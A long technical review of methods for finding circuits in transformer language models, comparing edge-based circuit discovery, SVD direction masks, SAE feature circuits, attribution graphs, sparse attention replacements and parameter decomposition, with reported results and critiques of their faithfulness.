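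How well edges can separate tasks also depends on how finely the researcher draws the graph. Senthil Kumar's graph of GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges, whereas Hanna and colleagues counted 32,491 in the same model. The counts differ only because the larger graph gives every head its own query, key and value inputs, 36 per layer, while the smaller one gives each attention layer a single input. In the smaller graph, cutting A→H would cut A off from all twelve heads in H's layer, so two tasks that use different heads in that layer could still share an edge.

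### Three methods for choosing edges

Automated circuit discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces what each carries with its value on a corrupted prompt. It then measures D, the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the pruned graph. The edge stays out if

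D(after removal) − D(before removal) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

One test of ACDC was the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the circuit that researchers had earlier found by hand. The hand-made IOI circuit has many more edges, 1,041, although it has only 26 heads.

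Because ACDC tests edges one at a time, the result can depend on the order. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC removes the first one it tests and then keeps the second, which now looks essential. Conmy and colleagues saw the order change their results in one case. ACDC also tends to miss parts that lower the model's score. With the logit difference as its metric, it never recovered the negative heads in the IOI circuit, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

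ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it tests. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) avoid this with edge attribution patching, which applies the straight-line estimate described earlier to edges and ranks them by its absolute value. The researcher sets the circuit's size by choosing how many of the top-ranked edges to keep.

Syed and colleagues found that these estimates correlated only weakly (R² = 0.27) with the measured effects of patching the same edges in the four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The method still agreed with hand-made circuits better than ACDC did overall, although ACDC did better on one of the three tasks. Rough estimates can be good enough to rank the important edges near the top. But agreement with a hand-made circuit is a weak standard, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, because the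 people who made it may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones.

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) treat the choice of edges as a training problem. They freeze the model's weights and give each edge a mask between 0 and 1, which blends the edge's clean value with its corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together, so the method takes combinations of edges into account. Training keeps the predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the number of open edges down towards a target. After training, they round each mask to 0 or 1. Masks on edges alone had trouble reaching very small circuits, so they added a second set of masks that can switch off all of a node's outgoing edges.

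On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, ACDC needed 2.65 times as many edges as edge pruning for an equally faithful circuit. With 200 examples and circuits of equal size, edge attribution patching was the fastest method, at 21 seconds, but its circuit diverged most from the full model, with a divergence of 3.47. Edge pruning took 46 minutes and had a divergence of 0.25, while ACDC took more than five hours and had a divergence of 0.92.

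Bhaskar and colleagues then applied edge pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times larger, on true-or-false expressions such as "(not False) and False". They searched for one circuit using prompts with instructions and another using prompts with three worked examples.

| Circuit in CodeLlama-13B | Edges kept, of 3,872,820 | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
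| Full model | all | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The 653 shared edges make up 62.7% of the smaller circuit, and together they perform much better than chance. Each circuit also works fairly well on the other kind of prompt, which is better evidence of a common mechanism than the overlap. But both kinds of prompt pose the same task, so these results don't show whether unrelated tasks use separate edges. A circuit of a thousand edges is also hard to understand, and Bhaskar and colleagues explained only a small region of theirs.

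### Different edges for the same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that two lists of edges can differ without reflecting a difference in the model, so different edges are not enough to tell two tasks apart. They used a copying task in which the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and has to produce D. They held the task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data, with four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each condition on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

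The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger, but these differences do not show that the model has separate mechanisms for common and rare tokens. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges that most bands shared retained at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands left the computation intact. Even repeated runs on the same band returned different edges.

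Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When several routes can carry the same information, a greedy search keeps only some of them, and a small change in the data can alter which ones. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and answering from memory. Ablation had confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components, and the tests found two mechanisms.

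A lack of shared edges between the circuits for two tasks is therefore weak evidence that the tasks use separate mechanisms. The better test is to run each circuit on the other task, as Bhaskar and colleagues did with their two kinds of prompt. Edges may still separate some tasks, because this study varied the data and not the task.

The study also found that many evaluations lose the advantage of edges, because they commonly keep every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. In the small graph above, both circuits would then include H→C and H→D, so the edges from H would no longer distinguish them. This shortcut tests a much larger circuit than the one in the diagram, and it raised the apparent accuracy of the circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

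### Edge circuits under other ablations

A circuit's performance also depends on the values that replace the removed edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their circuits collapse when the replacements are zeros and lose accuracy when they are means (mean ablation). Senthil Kumar also reports edge circuits whose score falls to 0.00 under mean ablation.

This is probably because a corrupted prompt shares almost everything with the clean one. If the two IOI prompts differ only in their names, the removed edges still carry the grammar of the sentence, the position of each word and the fact that a name should come next. The circuit has to supply only the difference between the prompts. Replacing the removed edges with zeros also removes the shared information, so the circuit has to do the whole task. A circuit that passes the test with corrupted prompts but fails the one with zeros may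 be a good account of how the model chooses between two names but not of how it completes the sentence.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* similarly argues that the algorithm the IOI circuit has to perform depends on how the rest of the model is ablated. When the study ablated everything except the circuit's edges at their specific token positions, the median faithfulness was well over 100%. This version best matches what Wang and colleagues proposed, so the score is worrying. Faithfulness also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the means, a number that has nothing to do with the model.

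Replacing activations with zeros sometimes works better than replacing them with activations from corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers whose correct circuits were known because a tool called Tracr had compiled the models from short programs. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros, at any threshold above zero, but did poorly with corrupted prompts. Neither method is therefore safe for every model, and an edge circuit is more convincing if it holds up under several kinds of replacement.

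Senthil Kumar tries to get clearer edge circuits by changing the model. *Circuit condensation* removes the weakest edges in rounds. After each round, it trains a small set of added weights so that the model reproduces its original predictions using only the remaining edges. Across four tasks and eight models, the resulting circuits had on average 8.1 times fewer edges than those a standard attribution method found in the unchanged models. On IOI, the condensed circuit used 24 heads, 17 of which had roles documented in earlier work. A circuit of matching accuracy in the unchanged model needed 61 heads, 36 of which had no documented role.

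Nineteen of these circuits were small enough to test every subset of their edges. A circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, and one of 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰. Of the 19, 11 had no removable edges. But the circuits belong to adapted models, and the added weights can shift computation from one route to another. The procedure doesn't reward an edge for carrying only one kind of information, so a condensed circuit may have fewer edges that each carry more information.

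### Low-rank channels between heads

An edge between two heads in GPT-2 small carries a vector of 768 numbers, but the sending head writes to only a 64-dimensional subspace, and the receiving head's query, key and value matrices each read from only a 64-dimensional subspace. Information passes directly from one head to the other only where the subspaces overlap. If the sending head writes one result to the subspace that the receiving head's query matrix reads and another to the subspace that its value matrix reads, the two results travel through separate channels, even though a graph of whole heads shows one edge.

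Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick developed this idea in *Talking Heads* (2024). *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) summarises that work as showing that heads communicate through specific directions of their weight matrices, which form low-rank channels in the residual stream.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure such channels from the weights alone. For two 64-dimensional subspaces S and S′, they find the closest pair of directions, one in each, then the closest pair perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on. If θ₁ to θ₆₄ are the angles between the pairs, then

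PK(S, S′) = Σᵢ cos² θᵢ

PK is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random subspaces of GPT-2 small's residual stream would score about 64²/768, or 5.3. An older measure, the composition score, is the size of the product of the two heads' weight matrices relative to the sizes of the original matrices. A few strong directions can dominate that score, whereas PK counts all directions equally.

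In GPT-2 small, the highest PK scores between one head's output and another's queries include those from the S-inhibition head 8.10 to the name mover 9.6 and two backup name movers. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found by intervention. Scores between the outputs of previous token heads and the keys of induction heads are also high, as expected. The value channels are harder to explain, because only one of the strongest connects two heads that belong to known IOI classes.

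A high score means that one head could pass information to another, but it doesn't show whether the head does so on a particular text or which of the shared directions a task uses. Finding that out requires examining individual directions on real inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues mention one method that does this, ACC++, which splits each head's QK matrix into directions and traces information through them in a single forward pass. The IOI circuits it traced for individual prompts fall into recurring families.

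### A mask over singular directions

Ahmad and colleagues make directions the units of the circuit, in MLP blocks as well as heads. They use singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σₖ σₖ · uₖ vₖᵀ

Each piece measures how much of the direction vₖ is in its input and writes that amount, scaled by σₖ, along uₖ. The vₖ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the uₖ. Ahmad and colleagues apply this decomposition to the QK and OV matrices of every head and to the two matrices of every MLP block. A QK matrix in GPT-2 small has 64 pieces, and an OV matrix has 65 once its bias is included. In a QK matrix, each piece matches one pattern in the attending token with another in the attended token.

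They then give every piece a mask mₖ between 0 and 1. In the OV and MLP matrices, the mask blends the current input x with the input x′ from a corrupted prompt:

output = Σₖ σₖ · uₖ vₖᵀ [ mₖ x + (1 − mₖ) x′ ]

This is edge pruning at a finer scale. In the QK matrices, the mask only weakens a piece, because comparing clean tokens with corrupted ones could produce meaningless matches. The model's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to minimise

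loss = KL( p ‖ p_masked ) + λ · Σₖ mₖ

where p and p_masked are the predictions of the original and masked models. The first term rewards fidelity and the second rewards small masks, with λ setting the balance. After training, a piece counts as kept if its mask exceeds 0.01.

Ahmad and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on IOI, on the greater-than task, and on sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", which the model must continue with "he" or "she". In the table, exact match is the share of prompts on which the masked model gives the same answer as the full one.

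| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Gender pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The four kinds of matrix contain about 37,000 directions in total, so even these small percentages mean that the masks keep roughly 3,200 directions for IOI, 1,800 for greater-than and 1,200 for pronouns. The paper also gives a higher sparsity for IOI, 98.66%, but that figure includes directions whose strength is practically zero, which could never have contributed anything.

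The masked model matches the full model fairly well on the pronoun task but clearly worse on greater-than, where the two agree only a third of the time. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, because each prompt has many correct years. But without an accuracy figure, the paper's claim that pruning over 95% of the directions had minimal impact is hard to accept.

### What the directions in a head do

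The paper's main example of a head with several functions is the name mover 9.6. One direction in its QK matrix attends to the first token of the text. Another separates people and objects from actions, with an average score of +3.52 for names and −4.44 for verbs such as "went" and "gave". A third favours names, especially on first mention. "Kevin" scores 5.22 the first time it appears and 2.07 the second.

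Ahmad and colleagues conclude that head 9.6 performs several independent computations, but these directions could be steps of one task. A head that only finds a name and copies it would also need to prefer names, avoid verbs, and have somewhere to attend when there is nothing to copy. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is a better example of polysemanticity because its behaviours occur in unrelated kinds of text, whereas this description of head 9.6 comes mostly from IOI sentences.

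A direction's attention pattern also doesn't show that the model needs that direction. On the greater-than task, one direction in head 9.1 attends most to the last two digits of the start year in 90.9% of prompts, yet its trained mask is almost zero. In head 10.0, one direction favors the indirect object in 54–59% of IOI sentences. Ahmad and colleagues read this as a partial bias towards the right answer, but choosing between the two names at random would pick the indirect object 50% of the time.

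To test the pronoun task causally, they found directions that write "he" or "she" and replaced each direction's activation with its average for the opposite gender. Changing only the masculine directions flipped 8.9% of predictions from "he" to "she", and changing only the feminine directions flipped 2.8% the other way. When they made the changed directions five times as strong, the figures rose to 100% and 99.1%. The directions can therefore control the pronoun, but at their normal strength the model evidently has other ways to choose it.

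### Perpendicular directions and overlapping functions

SVD always returns perpendicular directions, even when the functions inside the head are not perpendicular. If the head's functions are in superposition, they overlap by definition, so the SVD directions will not match them.

Suppose a head has two functions of equal strength. One detects a direction c and writes along a, and the other detects d and writes along b. All four directions have length 1, c and d are perpendicular, and a and b are 60° apart. SVD returns the direction halfway between a and b, with a strength of 1.22, and a direction perpendicular to it, with a strength of 0.71. Each mixes both functions equally. If a mask keeps only the stronger direction, c and d produce the same output, so later layers can't distinguish the two functions.

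Even if a and b were perpendicular, SVD could fail to separate two equally strong functions, because many pairs of directions would satisfy its definition equally well and the algorithm might return any of them. SVD reliably finds the true functions only when they differ in strength and are perpendicular in both what they read and what they write. The problem would be worse in a head with more than 64 functions, because its matrix has only about 64 directions.

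In the greater-than task, five of head 9.1's directions with a full mask attend most to the end of the start year in at least 73% of prompts. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as several components redundantly encoding the same thing, but SVD could equally be splitting a single function that doesn't line up with any one direction.

Ahmad and colleagues present perpendicular directions as an advantage because they form a natural set of axes for separating independent computations. They don't list the requirement that directions be perpendicular as a limitation, but they concede much of the objection to it. They write that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to meaningful subroutines, and that a task's computation may be spread over weaker directions. They also note that their masks can only scale a fixed set of axes, and suggest letting training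 adjust the directions slightly. Parameter decomposition goes further by learning rank-one pieces of the weights that need not be perpendicular. In models trained to have mostly zero weights, an edge is instead a single nonzero weight.

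## Circuits built from learned units: features and weight subcomponents

Singular value decomposition takes its directions from one weight matrix at a time and ignores how the model uses that matrix on real text. Other methods learn their units from the model's behaviour on a large sample of text. Some of these learn features from the model's activations and build circuits from those features. A more recent method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits the model's weights into learned pieces.

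### Circuits of SAE features

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. They kept each SAE's error as a node alongside the features, so the graph still computed exactly what the model does.

To find a circuit, they gave the model pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured its preference between "is" and "are". They estimated each node's effect on this preference with integrated gradients and kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold, then did the same for the edges between them.

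One of the circuits handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not the nearer "managers". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms. Others detect the boundary of the relative clause, and a second pathway uses them to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. Much of the same circuit appears for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", where a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb.

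This is much easier to follow than a list of heads, but the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21. Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to keep the circuit down to 86 nodes, so the part a person can read accounts for about a fifth of the model's preference. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because features in the earliest layers often respond to specific words, and the test sentences may not contain the words the circuit was built on.

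They also used a feature circuit to correct a classifier. The classifier had learned to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it relied heavily on gender. A person read the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. A comparison using neurons instead of features reached 75.5% on profession. Features therefore separated gender from profession better than neurons did, which makes them useful whether or not they are the model's own parts.

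### Replacement models and attribution graphs

SAE features describe the activations at particular points in a model, but they don't simplify the computation between those points. An MLP block that maps one set of features to another is still a nonlinear function of all its input features. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) addresses this with a *replacement model*, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP blocks. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

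The researcher then picks a single prompt and freezes the attention weights and the scaling factors of the model's normalisation steps at their values on that prompt. This makes the connections between features linear, so a feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the input tokens and the error nodes. Researchers call the graph of these contributions an *attribution graph*. If a feature's input is 5, with 3 from one earlier feature, 1.5 from a token and 0.5 from an error node, the graph attributes 60% of the input to the earlier feature and leaves 10% unexplained. The software library *circuit-tracer* makes such graphs by computing the direct contributions to every active feature and to the output logits.

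Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper, reports that the replacement model built from the largest cross-layer transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. Adding error nodes corrects whatever the features got wrong, but only for the prompt under study. If a researcher changes a feature in the graph, the errors and the attention weights keep their old values, whereas in the original model both might change.

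*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raises the more general objection that a transcoder has much wider layers than the MLP blocks it replaces, so it can represent computations that the original blocks could not. It may therefore produce the right output by computing it differently from the original blocks.

### Errors, splitting and absorption

Marks and colleagues found that removing the error nodes for the residual stream from feature circuits severely disrupted the model, and no circuit could then recover its full performance. Removing the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. *what is the functional role of sae errors*, a LessWrong post, notes that error nodes have no labels, are not sparse, and often carry a non-trivial share of the causal influence in attribution graphs, particularly on complex or unusual prompts. Such a graph can look like a complete explanation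 even though part of the mechanism runs through nodes that nobody can interpret.

Another problem is *feature splitting*. A larger dictionary can improve both its sparsity and its accuracy by replacing one broad feature with several narrow ones, each for a particular context. In the extreme, it could give every training example its own feature. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents on the same small model and found that the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. The number of nodes in a feature circuit therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

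*Feature absorption* is a related problem, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs where the general one should fire. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction a, and adds a second direction b when the word is "snake". A dictionary with the entries a and b needs two active features for "snake", while a dictionary with the entries a and a + b needs only one and reconstructs every word just as well. Training for sparsity favours the second dictionary, even though its "starts with S" feature does not fire on "snake".

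A circuit for naming first letters would then use one feature for most S-words and a different one for "snake", even though the model treats all these words alike. This could make the circuit's units look less consistent across examples than the model's mechanism is. It might explain some of the low reuse that Li and Subramani found for SAE features, though their experiments don't test this.

### Explaining where a head attends

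Freezing the attention weights also leaves out a large part of the computation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". The attribution graph for this prompt had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. This meant that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but the graph could not show why it attended there.

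Their method, *QK attribution*, relies on the fact that an attention score, before the weights are made to sum to 1, is a product of two residual vectors with a matrix between them. If SAEs write each vector as a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

score(q, k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(q) · fⱼ(k) · ( vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ ) + terms with constants and errors

Here q is the attending position, k is the position it attends to, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. The largest terms show which pairs of features, one at each position, contributed most to the attention score.

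In the Sally example, the relevant heads matched on two properties of the earlier token, being a name and being the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts.

They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads for this result. They attribute this to later heads compensating when some heads stop attending to the name. When they froze the attention of all other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit behave similarly, and a list of the heads active on this prompt would include only some of those able to perform the same function.

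Kamath and colleagues found similar results on a multiple-choice question. The model attended to the option that carried a "correct answer" feature, and attended more strongly when the context required an answer. They confirmed this by weakening the feature at the right option and adding it at a wrong one. The answer selection head that Luger and colleagues examined works this way on multiple-choice questions.

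The same work measures how much each head contributes to an edge between two features. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, the contribution of head h is

loading of h = a_s · a_t · ( v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s ) · A

where a_s and a_t are the two activations, W_O and W_V belong to head h, and A is the attention weight between the two positions. In a graph of this kind, heads are no longer the nodes. They carry information between features, and several heads can share one edge.

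Kamath and colleagues placed an SAE on the residual stream at every layer to compute these loadings. Without these intermediate points, the number of possible routes through successive heads would grow exponentially with the distance between two features. But this makes the MLP steps nonlinear again, so an edge that passes through an MLP block may hold only for that prompt. QK attribution also explains attention scores rather than attention weights. A head may attend to a token mainly because every other token had a low score, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

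### Sparse replacements for attention layers

A different approach replaces the attention layer with simpler units, as a transcoder does for an MLP block. Jermyn and colleagues developed *multi-token transcoders* to do this. Each feature has an encoder that detects something at an earlier token, a fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns that moves it, and a decoder that writes it at the later token. They trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model.

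They then trained a restricted version in which only one head could move each feature. To reach the same accuracy, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The team calls its findings "significant evidence of attention superposition" in the summary, but describes this experiment as a "moderate update" in favour of the idea in the detailed discussion.

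A feature that can mix several attention patterns has more freedom than one tied to a single head, so we would expect it to fit better for that reason alone. For example, some features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single head can do because attention weights are never negative. Comparing the two kinds of feature suggests that heads work together, but it doesn't identify a function or show that the layer has more functions than heads.

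He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, went further and let the replacement learn its own attention patterns. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention or Lorsa, trains thousands of small heads to reproduce the output of an attention layer. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of them replace the 12 original heads in each layer, and only 64 can be active at any token. Each one reads along one direction, w_v, and writes along one direction, w_o:

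zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · ( w_v · xⱼ )

output at i = Σ over the 64 units with the largest zᵢ of zᵢ · w_o

A Lorsa unit's activity is therefore a single number, like a neuron's, and researchers can trace it back to the earlier tokens that contributed to it. Some units match known heads, such as one that suppresses copying. In Llama-3.1-8B, others specialise in arithmetic. On "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 activates all three.

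He and colleagues also measured how many of the original heads each unit came from, by counting the fewest heads that together supplied more than 90% of its output. They report in the main text that about 25% of the units are spread across multiple heads, but in the appendix they report that about half of the units come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and a quarter from three or more. The 25% matches the last group, so it probably leaves out the units that span exactly two heads.

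The 90% cutoff is also strict, since a unit that received 85% of its output from one head and 6% from another would count as spanning two. Some units are clearly shared between heads. For example, one that performs induction only for the word "you" comes almost equally from two heads in layer 5. But both heads are known to do induction, so looking at either one alone would not be misleading.

Like other replacements, Lorsa is trained to match the original layer's output, which doesn't ensure that it computes that output in the same way. When He and colleagues fixed its attention patterns to those of the original heads, the unexplained share of the variance rose from about 11.3% to 12.4%. The freely trained units had evidently learned patterns that the original heads lack. These patterns could be cleaner descriptions of work that several heads share, or they could fit the output without reflecting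 how the original layer works. Lorsa units also don't have fully separate attention patterns. In Pythia-160M, groups of 64 units share query and key weights, because the results got much worse when each unit had small weights of its own.

### The trouble with one-dimensional outputs

Luger and colleagues object that Lorsa, multi-token transcoders and SAEs on attention outputs all use units that write along a single direction. A unit that copies "you" can't also copy "and", because that would require writing in a different direction. An induction head can copy many different words by one rule, so these methods have to split the rule over many units, although a person might better understand it as one behaviour. The same applies to succession, where a head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and 1 into 2.

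The units that He and colleagues list fit this description, including separate units for induction of "ve", last names and abbreviations, and for induction in Italian. He and colleagues regard such units as finer-grained versions of known heads. Grouping units that share an attention pattern might recover the general behaviour, but He and colleagues also found groups whose members had no clear connection in meaning.

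Allowing units to write in more dimensions raises the question of how many they need. Jermyn and colleagues expected features that move information in the same way to form small groups for narrow rules and large ones for general copying, but found a smooth range of sizes. Induction rules may range continuously from broad to narrow, in which case no fixed number of dimensions would suit them all. Luger and colleagues think many behaviours might need two to six dimensions, while others may need nearly as many as a whole head has. They expect a good method to split the line-width head into three units and keep the answer selection head as one.

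Computing attention scores may also require several dimensions. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "Aunt Sally" with "Aunt Mary Sue" in the prompt, they found that two separate matches contributed to the attention score. "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and the feature for names of aunts and uncles matched itself. The two matches interacted little, so a single pair of directions could not have produced the score.

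### Decomposing the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the company Goodfire, avoids training a replacement with a different architecture. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, plus a remainder Δ that training keeps small:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

As in SVD, each piece reads along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. But the directions of different pieces need not be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so VPD can in principle recover functions that overlap.

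Many sums of this kind give the same matrix, so the method looks for one in which the model needs few subcomponents on any given input. A separate network predicts a *causal importance* g_c for each subcomponent at each token, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs it in full). Training penalises high values, which pushes the network to assign them only to subcomponents the model needs.

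To check these predictions, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m_c that can take any value from g_c to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 may be on, off or anywhere in between. The model's outputs should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of masks. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so VPD samples some at random and uses an adversarial search to find others that change the outputs as much as possible.

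The requirement is stricter than that of ordinary ablation, which usually removes everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose two subcomponents write +3 and −3 along the same direction. Removing both changes nothing, so both would appear irrelevant under ordinary ablation. But an adversary can remove one and keep the other, which shifts the result by 3, so VPD has to mark both as important.

This also discourages splitting. If a decomposition replaced one general subcomponent with ten copies for ten contexts and marked only one as important at a time, an adversary could switch the other nine back on, and the output would be far too large. In a test with four limits on the number of subcomponents, the largest eight times the smallest, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000.

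Requiring subcomponents to have rank one doesn't ensure that they do only one thing. If two unrelated subcomponents write along the same direction u, their sum u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ is also rank one, so training could merge them. VPD adds a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often, which discourages such merges. Even so, the paper reports signs that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or strongly negative.

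The team trained a language model with 67 million parameters on ordinary text and applied VPD to it. The model has four layers, each with six attention heads. The team allowed 38,912 subcomponents across its 24 weight matrices, and 9,972 of these were live, meaning their average importance was more than negligible. The model used 205 of them at a typical token. The team also had another language model spot the odd one out among examples that activate a unit. It did about as well for subcomponents as for ordinary transcoder features, but only once the team ignored subcomponents with an importance below 0.1.

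### Attention to the previous token

The weight matrices of an attention layer cover all its heads, so a subcomponent can span several heads. In the query matrix, for example, the direction u_c divides into six slices, one for each head. The team studied layer 1, the second of the four, where head 1 looks like a standard previous token head, with about 60% of its attention going to the token just before the current one. Several other heads in the layer also attend to that token, but less strongly.

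An attention score in head h is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents, and each pair contributes

( v_Q · xᵢ ) · ( u_Qʰ · R u_Kʰ ) · ( v_K · xⱼ )

where u_Qʰ and u_Kʰ are the slices for head h, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The outer factors are the same for every head. Only the middle factor differs, so a single pair can direct several heads to the same place.

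The first sign that this happens is the size of the slices. Most query and key subcomponents in the layer have weights in every head, and none is confined to one. The paper rightly calls this weak evidence. Ignoring the rotation, if a head's query slice is (1, 0) and its key slice is (0, 1), both have length 1 but their dot product is 0, so the pair has no effect on attention in that head. VPD's training also doesn't reward keeping a subcomponent within one head, so some of the spread may be incidental.

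Query subcomponent 316 is important at 96.7% of tokens, and key subcomponent 329 at 99.8%. Their product is largest for nearby tokens and weak or negative for distant ones, in head 1 and in other heads. This pattern would be expected if the pair made heads attend to recent tokens, but the evidence comes from reading the weights rather than changing them.

To test causation, the team ablated query subcomponents one at a time. Removing subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other made no visible difference. Because subcomponent 316 also interacts with subcomponents outside the pair, the team then removed only the pair's contribution to the attention scores. On the prompts examined, this eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

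These two tests are good evidence that one mechanism directs attention in several heads, but they don't measure how much the model's predictions depend on that attention. The heads mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, which overlap about as much as chance would produce. So the heads don't seem to be copies of one another, and each may fetch different information about the previous token, though the paper considers this evidence weak.

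Number 316 also works with another key subcomponent, number 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. In most of the heads, this pair directs attention to such boundaries further back. Both behaviours span several heads, and head 1 takes part in both, so studying head 1 alone would give an incomplete account of either.

A third behaviour, which links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it" or "there", happens mostly in head 3, with a smaller part in head 5. This makes it less likely that previous-token attention appears widely spread across heads only because VPD spreads every behaviour that way.

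### How well the subcomponents reproduce the model

The model predicts text noticeably worse when it runs only on the subcomponents that VPD marks as important. The table shows its average prediction error on new text, and the last column shows the share of the original training compute at which the model had the same error.

| What runs | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
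| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents partly removed at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A rise from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02 means the model's typical probability for the right next token falls by 21% to 27%. The 205 subcomponents used at a typical token thus approximate what the model does there. Other methods don't clearly do better. Earlier work replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents and recovered 10% on the same measure, though comparisons between such different models are rough.

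The decomposition also fails when an adversarial search for harmful masks runs long enough. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 25.3 after 160, by which point the predictions bore no resemblance to the original model's. All these masks altered only subcomponents that VPD had marked as less than fully important, so some combinations of those subcomponents matter a great deal.

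Perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, since an adversary could add up tiny amounts of interference from many parts that the model isn't really using. But the paper leaves open how much robustness is enough. This matters because VPD is meant to let researchers combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model. If parts left out of an explanation can disturb it, the combined account may not hold.

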